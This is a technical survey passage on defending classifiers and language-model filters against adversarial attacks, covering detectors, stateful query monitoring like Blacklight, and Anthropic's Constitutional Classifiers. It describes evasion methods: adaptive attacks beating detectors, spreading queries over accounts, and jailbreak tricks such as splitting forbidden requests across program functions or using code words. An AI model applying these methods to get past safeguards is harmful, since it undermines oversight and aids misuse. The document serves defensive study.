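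The dropout detector runs the network many times with some neurons randomly switched off and flags the input if the answers vary. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed 60% of the time. They then looked for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once, much as expectation over transformation does, and succeeded 98% of the time. They considered this the only one of the ten detectors not completely broken. It also needs the most computing. With the 30 runs per input that they used, the filter would use about 300,000 units of computing per attack.

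He, Wei and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), asked whether several weak defences could make a strong one. They tested three combinations against an attacker who knew everything about them:

| Combination | Images | Compared with | Change needed before | Change needed with the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | Its stronger part alone | 3.86 | 4.76 (+23%) |
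| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | Its stronger part alone | 0.945 | 0.601 (−36%) |
| Specialist classifiers | Digits | One ordinary classifier | 3.65 | 3.87 (+6%) |
| Three unrelated detectors | CIFAR-10 | No defence | 0.11 | 0.18 (+60%) |

(The specialists are classifiers trained on groups of easily confused classes. The system distrusts an image if they and a general classifier are not confident of the same answer.)

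The 60% for the unrelated detectors is measured from an undefended network. One of those detectors, the second classifier on inner layers, raised the required change by 34% on its own in Carlini and Wagner's tests, so combining it with the other two probably added much less than 60%.

On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing was easier to fool than colour reduction alone, which is one of its parts. When a system classifies only the image with fewer colours, the attacker has to fool the classifier on that copy. The combined system only checks that its answers on different versions of the image are similar enough, so, as He and colleagues explain, the attacker doesn't have to fool the strongest part completely. The alarm threshold came from the digit tests, but one strict enough to catch the attacked CIFAR-10 images would also have flagged many innocent ones, because the attacked images produced less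 disagreement between answers on average than the innocent originals.

He and colleagues also checked how often images built to evade one of the three unrelated detectors evaded the other two. Images built against the second classifier that runs on inner layers evaded the separate second classifier 51% of the time and kernel density estimation 92% of the time. Images built against kernel density estimation, the weakest of the three on these pictures, evaded the other two only about 20% of the time. An attacker who beats the strongest detector has therefore often beaten the weaker ones. Each attack took at most three minutes to compute.

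### MagNet's random choice

*MagNet: A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines detectors with a cleaning step. It uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce ordinary images, which reproduce unusual images badly. One detector therefore flags images with a large reproduction error. Another compares the classifier's outputs on the image and on its reproduction. If neither flags the image, the system classifies the reproduction, which may no longer contain a small adversarial change.

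Meng and Chen accepted that an attacker who knew all the parameters would defeat their defense. They therefore suggested training many autoencoders and picking one at random for each input or session, much as cryptography relies on random keys. The random choice could apply to both detecting and cleaning, but they tested it only for cleaning, with eight autoencoders and no detectors.

Images built against one autoencoder fooled it almost every time, but the system labelled more than 90% of them correctly when it used a different one. When it chose at random among eight autoencoders, its accuracy was about 81%, which is roughly what we should expect if seven out of eight choices differ from the one the attacker prepared for. That figure doesn't measure how hard it is to fool all eight at once, which is what the defence depends on.

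In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked the whole MagNet system, including its detectors. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for images that fooled all of them. These images also fooled the defender's autoencoders, which the attackers had never seen, 99% of the time on digits and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average change to an image rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

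The attacker therefore has to make changes 37% to 50% larger and train 32 small networks once. In Meng and Chen's own tests, MagNet lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%. For the filter, the same drop would add 38,000 mistakes or refusals a day, or 380 per attack.

Choosing randomly among similar models adds little protection because one image can fool them all. Secret keys worked better for Google's file classifier, perhaps because each key makes the model read quite different data.

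### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, a detector that works against changes of a given size can be turned into a classifier that works against changes half that size. Noticing that something is wrong with an image seems easier than working out what it originally showed, but this result limits how much easier it can be.

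Suppose a detector is robust up to distance ε. This means that the system accepts the original image and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Anybody with this detector could build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the system on the input. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and return the label of that one.
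3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 will find an accepted input, because the original image is within ε/2 and the system accepts it. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 from the attacked image, and so at most ε from the original. The system correctly labels every accepted input within ε of the original, so the answer is right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

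Conversely, a classifier robust up to ε/2 gives a detector robust up to ε if the defender rejects every input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This rule can also reject unaltered images, so it may lower accuracy on them.

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published claims were plausible. One detector paper reported 95% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 19% of attacks missed and 20% of innocent images flagged, for changes up to an ℓ₂ size of 4. If we subtract the three error rates from 100%, at least 56% of images should be safe. The theorem then implies that a classifier can exist with 56% accuracy against changes up to size 2, but the best known classifier reached only 10%. Claims for 12 of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined implied classifiers far better than any known. Most of the detectors' designers had tested only attacks that ignored the detector, so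 the claims were most likely wrong.

The weak point of the argument is computing time, because step 2 has to search an enormous number of possible images, which is impractical for a neural network. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector even if every equally robust classifier is too slow to use. Tramèr considers this unlikely because nobody knew how to make classifiers more robust by giving them unlimited time to answer, and the main shortage seemed to be training data, which the construction doesn't increase. That judgement rests on the methods of the time, and Tramèr leaves open whether a fast version of the construction exists.

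Detectors can still be useful despite the theorem, because doubling the change an attacker needs would be a real gain. Provable defences came close to this. The best certified classifier got 39% of CIFAR-10 images right despite changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and a certified detector protected 37% against changes of up to 8/255. But the theorem requires a proper measure of distance, so it doesn't cover attackers who paste a patch onto a picture, and it is of little use against those who rewrite a whole prompt.

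### Layered safeguards on language models

Most recent tests of detectors for language models use attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. For example, *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses published jailbreaks to test detectors that read internal activations, and notes that attackers who know about such detectors can optimise against them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did test attacks that adapted to whichever safeguards were in place. They protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, with seven safeguards: a filter for improbable text, a simpler test for odd characters and words, two probes, an instruction encouraging refusals, a vote over altered prompts, as in SmoothLLM, and a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers.

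| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| The best of the six without the guard model | 65% |
| All six without the guard model | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven | 2% |

If the six weaker safeguards had failed independently, about 14% of attacks would have got past all of them. Counting only the harmful requests for which attackers had beaten every safeguard separately gave a more careful estimate of 47%, which was still too low. The probe that ranked prompts so well blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the 300 attacked ones.

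The full set of safeguards also led to many more refusals of harmless requests. The unprotected model refused 8% of the benchmark's harmless requests, the guard model raised this to 26%, and all seven safeguards raised it to 83%. Of the 100 harmless requests, the combination refused 23 that no single safeguard refused, because some safeguards alter what the later ones see. The benchmark's harmless requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals. Still, the six extra safeguards improved protection by at most one percentage point, which is within the margin of error.

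A second kind of attack succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first kind, even though it used about 24 prompts per request instead of about 720. A defender who had tested only the first kind would have badly overestimated how well the guard model worked.

On Llama 2, which refuses far more readily, the seven safeguards blocked all 300 attacks but also every harmless request. Both models are small and old, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

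*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a much smaller test of a set of 34 detectors for prompt injection. Attacks aimed at one detector defeated it completely. The full set was strong against some kinds of attack and weaker against others, but the test used only 20 adaptive inputs, which is too few to show much about the set's overall strength.

### Where diversity has helped

Combining detectors has helped most when they examine different data. In *WAInjectBench*, one attack hid its instructions among other text in a pop-up window. The five text detectors together caught 1.4% of these attacks, but a model that looked at screenshots caught 75%, because a pop-up changes how the page looks. For instructions hidden in malicious emails and messages, raising an alarm whenever any detector did caught 71%, compared with 55% for the best text detector. None of these attacks were designed to evade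 the detectors, so an attacker who adapts to them might do better.

A weak detector can also be worth adding if it stops one easy attack and rarely flags harmless inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter for improbable text did nothing against fluent prompts, but it blocked every prompt that reused one ready-made string of odd characters. Without the filter, that string worked on 32% of harmful requests. The filter blocked none of the benchmark's harmless requests, so in that test it removed an attack that takes almost no effort, with very little downside for the defender.

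## Deciding that an attack is probably under way

Almost every input is harmless, so most of the computation spent on voting over noisy copies is unnecessary. A defender can avoid most of it with a gate, a lightweight test that selects which inputs to vote on. Any lightweight detector could serve as the gate, but attacks are rare, so even a good detector's flags are usually false alarms.

### How much one flag proves

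Suppose the gate catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of innocent inputs. If the filter receives a million inputs a day and 100 of them are attacks, the gate flags 90 attacks and 9,999 innocent inputs. Only 0.9% of these 10,089 flagged inputs are attacks. Catching every attack would raise that share only to 1.0%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.3%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that makes it easy to add more evidence:

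$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{innocent}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{innocent})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{innocent})}$$

Before the gate flags an input, the odds that it is an attack are 1 to 9,999. An attack is 90 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent input, so a flag raises the odds to 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111.

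Whether that is enough depends on what the defender does next. Let B be the harm that a response prevents when the input is an attack, and C the harm that it does when the input is innocent. Responding is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above

$$\frac{C}{B+C}$$

If suspending an innocent user is as bad as missing ten attacks, the defender should be at least 91% sure of an attack before suspending anyone. If the response is only a short delay, and delaying an innocent user is a hundredth as bad as missing an attack, a 1% probability is enough. A single flag from this gate raises the probability to almost 1%.

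### Adding a second signal

If a second detector has the same error rates as the gate and its errors are independent of the gate's, its flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 90 again. The inputs that both detectors flag each day are 81 attacks and about 100 innocent inputs, so 45% of them are attacks. Among inputs that a third such detector also flags, the share is 99%.

Two detectors often raise false alarms on the same inputs, though. Two tests for odd characters, for example, will probably both flag a message full of computer code. If the second detector flags half of the innocent inputs that the gate flagged, about 5,000 innocent inputs remain, and only 1.6% of the inputs flagged by both are attacks.

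A user's other inputs can provide more independent evidence. Suppose the filter's million inputs come from 50,000 accounts that send 20 each, and all 100 attacks come from five of those accounts. The gate flags about 18 of the 20 inputs from each attacker, but an innocent account seldom gets more than one or two flags.

| Flags needed to suspect an account | Innocent accounts suspected per day | Attackers' share of suspected accounts |
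|---|---|---|
| 2 | 843 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 50 | 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 99% |

With a threshold of five flags, the defender would wrongly suspect an innocent account about once every two weeks. A gate can therefore identify attackers almost perfectly even if 99% of its individual flags are wrong.

This result depends on false alarms falling on users at random, which they don't. Suppose the filter looks for nudity, and 500 of the accounts belong to swimwear shops whose pictures the gate flags 20% of the time. The overall false alarm rate could still be 1%, but about 185 of the shops would reach five flags every day, and attackers would make up less than 3% of suspected accounts. Comparing each account with its own past would help, because a shop's flag rate is steady.

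### Looking for near-duplicates

An attacker who searches by sending queries leaves another kind of trace, because the search tries thousands of small changes to the same input. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that in ImageNet tests, consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two random pictures. A defender can look for such near-duplicates even if every query looks harmless by itself.

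Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced this approach against adversarial inputs. "Stateful" means that the detector keeps a record of past queries. Theirs works as follows:

1. A small neural network turns each query into a list of 256 numbers. Its training makes the lists similar for pictures that look alike, even after a rotation, a shift or a change of brightness.
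2. The service stores this list under the user's account.
3. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its record.

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. This is an easy test because real users often send series of similar photographs. Requiring 50 similar queries protects users who send only a few, but also lets every attacker make about 50 queries per account before the detector can flag them.

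Storing the lists is cheap. Each list takes 512 bytes, so even a user who sent 1,800 queries a minute, the limit on Google's image service at the time, would fill 5.5 GB in 100 hours, which cost about 14 cents a month to store. With the lists, the service also doesn't have to keep users' pictures.

The difficulty of an attack is measured here by the number of accounts the attacker loses. A standard label-only attack needed about 14,700 queries to produce one adversarial image and set off the detector 288 times. Chen and colleagues then tried attacks that disguise each query by altering the whole picture. The best of these succeeded 76% of the time and set off the detector 97 times on average. When they replaced the detector's neural network with a direct comparison of pixel values, the same attack set it off only 12 times, so most of the protection came from the network's ability to recognise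 pictures that look alike.

They also estimated what it would take to avoid detection with a single account. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, an attacker who waited for old ones to expire would need over a year. If it kept the last 10,000 queries, pushing old ones out with filler queries would raise the price of an attack from about $20 to about $1,500. An attacker would therefore prefer to buy 97 new accounts if they cost less than about $15 each.

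### One record for all accounts

Blacklight, which its designers published in final form in 2022, compares each query with those of every user, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker. That requires a much faster search. Blacklight uses hashes, short codes computed from data in such a way that nobody can work backwards from the code, and any change to the data gives an unrelated code. It processes an image in these steps:

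1. Round every pixel value to the nearest coarse step, 50 levels apart, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Write the image as one long row of values, and compute a hash for every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for large images). A secret number goes into each hash, so an attacker can't predict it.
3. Keep the 50 hashes with the highest values as the image's fingerprint.
4. Look up these hashes in the common record. If any earlier fingerprint shares more than 25 of them, reject the query.

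A small change to the image affects only a few of the runs, so most of the fingerprint stays the same. The search takes about the same time however many queries the record holds. At 32 bytes per hash, a fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, so the filter could store one day's record of a million inputs in less than 2 GB. Li and colleagues suggest emptying the record about once a day and choosing a new secret number.

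On four image benchmarks, Blacklight detected four of the five attacks tested within two to seven queries on average, and the fifth within 19 to 48. When it rejected every query it flagged, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless test images. At that rate, it would wrongly flag up to 1,000 of the filter's inputs a day.

That last figure comes from collections of unrelated pictures. Blacklight raises an alarm after only one similar query, and on a social network thousands of people may post the same meme in a day. The shared record that defeats attackers with many accounts would also match these users' posts with one another.

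### Attacks that adapt to the detector

Both detectors did much worse against later attacks. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four stateful detectors, using adaptive versions of six known attacks against Blacklight and two of the others. For every combination of detector and dataset, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more, although the original attacks had failed completely against Blacklight. On CIFAR-10, one attack that needs about 900 queries without a defence needed about 1,540 against Blacklight. At the prices of commercial image services, the detectors added from under $1 to about $18 to the cost of an attack.

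Making Blacklight stricter didn't stop the attacks. Feng and colleagues changed its threshold so that it also rejected queries that were less similar to earlier ones. This raised false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, which for the filter would mean about 9,000 a day instead of 2,000, and every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Running Blacklight together with another detector of the same kind didn't help much either, since the best attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

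The results for text were similar. Blacklight cut the success rate of TextFooler, the word-swapping attack, from 100% to 0%. A preliminary adaptive version of the attack succeeded 78% of the time, but it had to alter 20% of the words on average.

Attackers could beat the detector of Chen and colleagues without disguising their queries, because attacks had come to need so few. Six ordinary attacks succeeded with 2 to 21 accounts each. The fastest needed only 67 queries, so the 50 that each account could make before being detected covered most of the search.

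In these dollar prices, every query costs the same, including the ones that Blacklight rejected. A service that also suspended accounts after repeated rejections would make the adaptive attacks more expensive, but Feng and colleagues didn't measure by how much.

### Similar queries that lead somewhere

A newer detector tries to separate attacks from innocent series of similar pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, start from the fact that an attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. The model's scores therefore tend to drift during an attack, whereas they should vary at random over a series of similar but innocent pictures. Their detector has two stages:

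1. It collects similar queries into groups, using a near-duplicate test like Blacklight's but with coarser rounding and more secret randomness.
2. Once a group has at least 15 queries, it takes the model's score for the class of the first query and follows it through the group. It flags the group if a standard statistical test, the Ljung–Box test, shows that later scores depend on earlier ones.

The second stage removes false alarms, so the first can be more sensitive. The table shows how many of the 100 series of each kind each detector flagged. Each series consisted of 50 ImageNet queries.

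| Detector | Attacks | Unrelated pictures | Noisy copies of one picture | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-stage detector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a clear improvement, but a real service should still expect false alarms. With the threshold Lee and colleagues chose, the statistical test should flag about one in 40 series that have no trend. Real video can also have trends, for example when the light fades in the evening.

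The detector reacts more slowly than Blacklight, needing about 45 queries on ImageNet. In tests by Qin and colleagues, Square Attack needed an average of only 77 queries against the undefended ImageNet model. The detector's memory use peaked at about 25 MB on streams of only about 30,000 queries, for which Blacklight's fingerprints would take about 48 MB. At the speed measured on ImageNet, checking the filter's million daily inputs would take about 83 minutes without parallel processing.

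The evidence on adaptive attackers is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran two of the attacks from Feng and colleagues against the first stage, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. But in the same test, both attacks failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. The attacks were evidently weaker in this test, so their failure is little evidence that the new detector can stop adaptive attackers. Lee and colleagues did not test attacks that try to hide the drift in the scores from the second stage.

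Even an imperfect detector of this kind can make other defences more useful. Fu and colleagues note that watching past queries limits how many queries an attacker can make. Noisy answers force the attacker to make more queries, so the two defences should work better together than either does alone.

### Why flagged queries matter more than queries

A defender can detect many searches for a way past a content filter from the filter's ordinary decisions, without keeping a record of near-duplicates. Someone trying to get a banned picture past the filter learns most from versions that the filter might either block or allow, and it blocks many of them. Debenedetti and colleagues measured five label-only attacks on ImageNet, treating the class to be evaded as the banned one, and found that between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged.

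The total number of queries is a poor measure of how hard such an attack is to carry out. Facebook lets users upload 1,000 photos to an album, but restricts an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from published rules like these that one account can make 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones.

Their test on a commercial nudity detector shows how the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. They ran the RayS attack and a stealthier version of it that approaches the banned region from the permitted side:

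| | RayS | Stealthier version |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 225 | 311 |
| Price at $1.50 per thousand | $0.34 | $0.47 |
| Flagged queries | 172 | 79 |
| Accounts used, at seven flags each | 25 | 12 |

The stealthier attack uses 38% more queries in total, but fewer than half as many are flagged. An attacker who has to obtain a new account after every seven flags would clearly prefer it.

Debenedetti and colleagues therefore suggest judging defences by the number of flagged queries an attacker needs before succeeding. This number also measures how much evidence the defender will have by then. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent queries, an innocent user would get about three flags in 311 queries, so 79 flags would leave almost no doubt that an attack was under way if they all came from one account.

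### Patterns across all traffic

Flags are harder to interpret when they are spread across many accounts. Twelve accounts with about seven flags each look much less suspicious than one account with 79. A defender can combine the evidence by counting flags per group of near-duplicate inputs, regardless of account, or per group of accounts that share a phone number or payment card.

Language models can benefit from the same approach. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a 2026 report by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that beat filters that judge one exchange at a time. The report found that the attack drew repeated flags while it was being developed, and it recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges.

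The simplest pattern to check is the total number of flags. If false alarms are independent, the filter's daily total of 10,089 will usually vary by about 100 in either direction. The 90 flags from an ordinary day's attacks are too few to stand out from that variation. If the number of attacks rose to 1,000, the total would rise by about 800, which chance could hardly explain. Each flag would also be stronger evidence of an attack, because 8% of flagged inputs would be attacks instead of 0.9%. Holidays and news events make real traffic vary more than this, so a defender would need to compare the total with those from similar days in the past.

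None of these methods can detect a search that never reaches the service, such as one on a substitute model. An attacker who doesn't care which picture gets through needs no search and can submit unrelated pictures until one is mislabeled. Chen and colleagues point out that their classifier, which was 92% accurate, would mislabel about one in 13 such pictures without any attack.

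## Using the costly measures only under suspicion

A defender who has a gate can keep the vote over noisy copies, or any other costly measure, for the inputs that the gate flags. The system then treats each input as follows:

1. Run the gate.
2. If the gate doesn't flag the input, run the model once and return its answer.
3. If the gate flags the input, apply the costly measure.
4. If the result is clear, answer or refuse accordingly. If it isn't, pass the input to a stronger check or a human reviewer.

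On average, the defence adds this much computing to each input:

$$c_{\text{gate}} + q\,c_{\text{costly}}$$

Here c_gate is the compute the gate uses, c_costly is the compute the costly measure uses, and q is the share of inputs the gate flags.

The gate from the running example flags 10,089 of the filter's million daily inputs, so q is about 1%. A vote over 100 copies then adds about one unit per input on average. The total is about 2.0 million units a day plus the gate, compared with 100 million when the vote runs on every input. The extra computing per attack falls from 990,000 units to about 10,000. But the gate misses 10 of the 100 daily attacks, so they never reach the vote. If the vote stops 80% of the attacks that reach it, the system stops 72% of all attacks.

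The gate has to use very little computing. One that uses as much as the model would add a million units a day, about as much as all the votes. Cutting the gate's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the votes to about 109,000 units a day, and almost any gate would then use more computing than the votes.

Gating also limits the loss of accuracy, which can matter more than the extra computing. If every input got a vote over 100 copies, the 2019 smoothed classifier would abstain on about 120,000 inputs a day. If only flagged inputs got a vote, it would abstain on about 1,200 at the same rate. The true number is probably higher, because innocent inputs that look suspicious tend to be hard to classify, but it can't exceed the 9,999 that the gate flags. The defender can also keep an ordinary classifier for unflagged inputs and use the less accurate, noise-trained one only for votes.

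### Anthropic's filters for Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published detailed figures for a gated defence. Its first Constitutional Classifiers checked prompts and answers separately to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generated their training examples from a written "constitution" of what is allowed and forbidden. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it needed 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

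*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways past that version. An attacker could scatter a forbidden request across the functions of a computer program and ask Claude to reassemble it, or have Claude use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. These tricks get past the filter but also make the model's answers less reliable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, two attacks of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find tricks that do less damage.

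Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt while Claude is still writing. It needed 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues added a gate. In their first design, a small classifier screened everything and sent about 10% of traffic to a classifier three times its size. If the large classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the formula gives an average of 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. In practice, computing fell by a factor of 5.4, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient large classifier.

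The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe:

1. While Claude writes, the probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and averages it over neighbouring words, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high:

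$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe sent 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, so the formula gives about 0.055 units per exchange instead of 0.43. This agrees with the eightfold saving they report.

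The final decision still uses the probe's score because the probe shares fewer mistakes with the separate classifier than two separate classifiers share with each other. In tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe and the small classifier together outperformed two separate classifiers while using less computing.

The table compares the four systems. "Computing" means the extra computing for the filters, relative to the first generation. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

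| System | Computing | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for the comparison | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the most convincing result. Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7%.

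The improvement in refusals is less clear. The final system flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a month-long trial in December 2025. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% refused by the rebuilt first-generation system. The version without a probe refused even less. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifier did, so the refusals may mainly affect scientists.

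The evidence on robustness comes from people whom Anthropic invited to break the final system. In about 1,736 hours, they found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and no universal one, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. That is encouraging, but the numbers are small. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. They would produce only about one universal jailbreak, so finding none is weak evidence of improvement. The version without a probe also passed this kind of test, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it with automated tools and a lot of effort.

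OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first stage looks for the topic instead of signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter doesn't have to recognise new jailbreaks as long as the subject remains visible, but it also sends harmless questions, such as biology students' homework, to the second stage.

### Voting in stages

The defender can also use the vote over noisy copies itself as the test for suspicion, starting with a few copies and adding more only if the result is close.

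Every extra look at the count is another chance to stop on a lucky streak, so the stages have to share the permitted error. Suppose the defender wants the 0.1% limit that Cohen and colleagues used for PREDICT, and allows each of two stages 0.05%:

1. Run the base classifier on 20 noisy copies. If one class has at least 18 votes, return it.
2. Otherwise run it on 80 more. If one class has at least 68 of the 100 votes, return it. If none does, abstain.

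If the classifier assigns the leading class to 95% of all possible noisy copies, the first stage decides the vote 92% of the time, and the average vote uses 26 copies instead of 100. If the share is only 80%, the average is about 84 copies. If the share were 95% for every input, the filter would use 26 million units a day without any other gate.

That is much more than the 2.0 million with a good detector, but no attack can avoid the vote. The 0.1% limit also holds for attacked inputs if the noise is fresh, whereas a detector's miss rate holds only for the attacks it was tested on. The defender can combine the two by using a staged vote on the inputs the detector flags.

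Staging can help with certificates too, because most inputs don't need a large sample. ETH SRI, a research group in Zurich, found that taking more samples barely increased the certified radius except at very large radii. Combining several networks increased it more. A combination of three small networks outperformed one much larger network and used less computing.

### One run in place of 1,950

Certificates for live inputs can use a different kind of gate, which looks for inputs that are safe enough to skip the costly step. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call theirs a proxy certificate. The defender prepares it as follows:

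1. Collect a few hundred ordinary inputs, without labels, and try to certify each with the full procedure at the chosen radius.
2. Run the base classifier on one noisy copy of each input and record its confidence in the class that won the vote.
3. Set a confidence threshold that inputs without a full certificate rarely pass. Make it strict enough to allow for any change within the radius.

For a live input, the system chooses the class by a vote over 50 noisy copies. It then runs the classifier on one more noisy copy and approves the answer if the confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise, it computes the full certificate, which takes 1,950 more runs.

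On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, this took 829 runs per image on average instead of 2,000. The average implies that about 40% of the images needed the full certificate, since 51 + 0.40 × 1,950 is about 830. The saving is much smaller than in the filter example because the gate there passes on only 1% of the inputs.

The system approved 72.35% of the images, while the full certificate alone approved 70.06%. The difference is the 2.29% of images that the proxy approved without support from the full certificate, so it is not a gain in robustness. Without the fallback, the proxy needed only 51 runs per image but approved 56.11% of the images. The method also works only for small changes. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved 29% of the images, compared with 55% for the full certificate, and the paper reports no proxy result for this network at 0.75. The change that caused the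 panda to be classified as a gibbon was about 1.5 in size.

The proxy's guarantee is also weaker. An ordinary certificate applies to a single input, with at most a 0.1% chance of error, whereas the proxy's guarantee is an average over inputs. If an attacker changed every input in the worst possible way within the radius, the proxy would approve a changed answer for at most 5% of them. This is stronger than the guarantee for the surrogate of Park and colleagues, which covers only unaltered inputs. But it still assumes that the original inputs are typical of the traffic, and attackers choose their own originals. If banned pictures make up one in 10,000 inputs, the proxy could fail on all of them and stay well within the 5%.

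Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method to audit datasets, monitor robustness and decide when to run the full certificate, tasks where a limited error rate may be tolerable.

Staging the full certificate might save as much without weakening the guarantee. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.14 requires the leading class to win more than 61% of all noisy copies. If the 0.1% error is split evenly between two stages, 78 votes out of 100 are enough to certify an image at the first stage. In the paper's test, the full procedure certified 55% of the images at a radius of 0.5, which requires a share above 84%. Nearly all of those images would pass after 100 copies. Including the 50 copies that choose the class, an image would need at most about 1,000 runs on average. Stopping early on images that are unlikely to be certified would probably bring the average below 829. Zargarbashi and colleagues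 leave early stopping to future work, so nobody has made this comparison on real images.

### Why the noise can't simply follow the suspicion

Adding more noise to suspicious inputs than to ordinary ones breaks the theorem behind the certified radius, although it would reduce the accuracy lost to noise on ordinary inputs.

The proof compares the cloud of noisy copies around the original input with the cloud around the altered one, and assumes that the two differ only in position. If the noise level depends on the input, the attacker's change can also alter the cloud's width. Suppose the system uses σ = 0.25 for ordinary inputs and σ = 1 for suspicious ones. An ordinary image whose leading class wins 99% of the votes would seem to have a radius of 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A change of size 0.1 is within that radius, but if it triggers suspicion, the system takes the vote with σ = 1, and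 the 99% measured at σ = 0.25 doesn't establish which class would win.

Even a small difference in σ matters because an image has so many values. In a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 puts nearly every copy at a distance of about 97 from the original, give or take 0.2. With σ = 0.26, the distance is about 101. The two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap, so a base classifier could give one answer for all of the first set and another for all of the second.

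The same problem affects a gate that switches the vote on and off. The certificate describes what the vote would return for every nearby input, but some of those inputs may not trigger the gate, so the model would classify them in a single run. The gated system therefore has no certified radius unless the defender can also prove how the gate behaves near the input.

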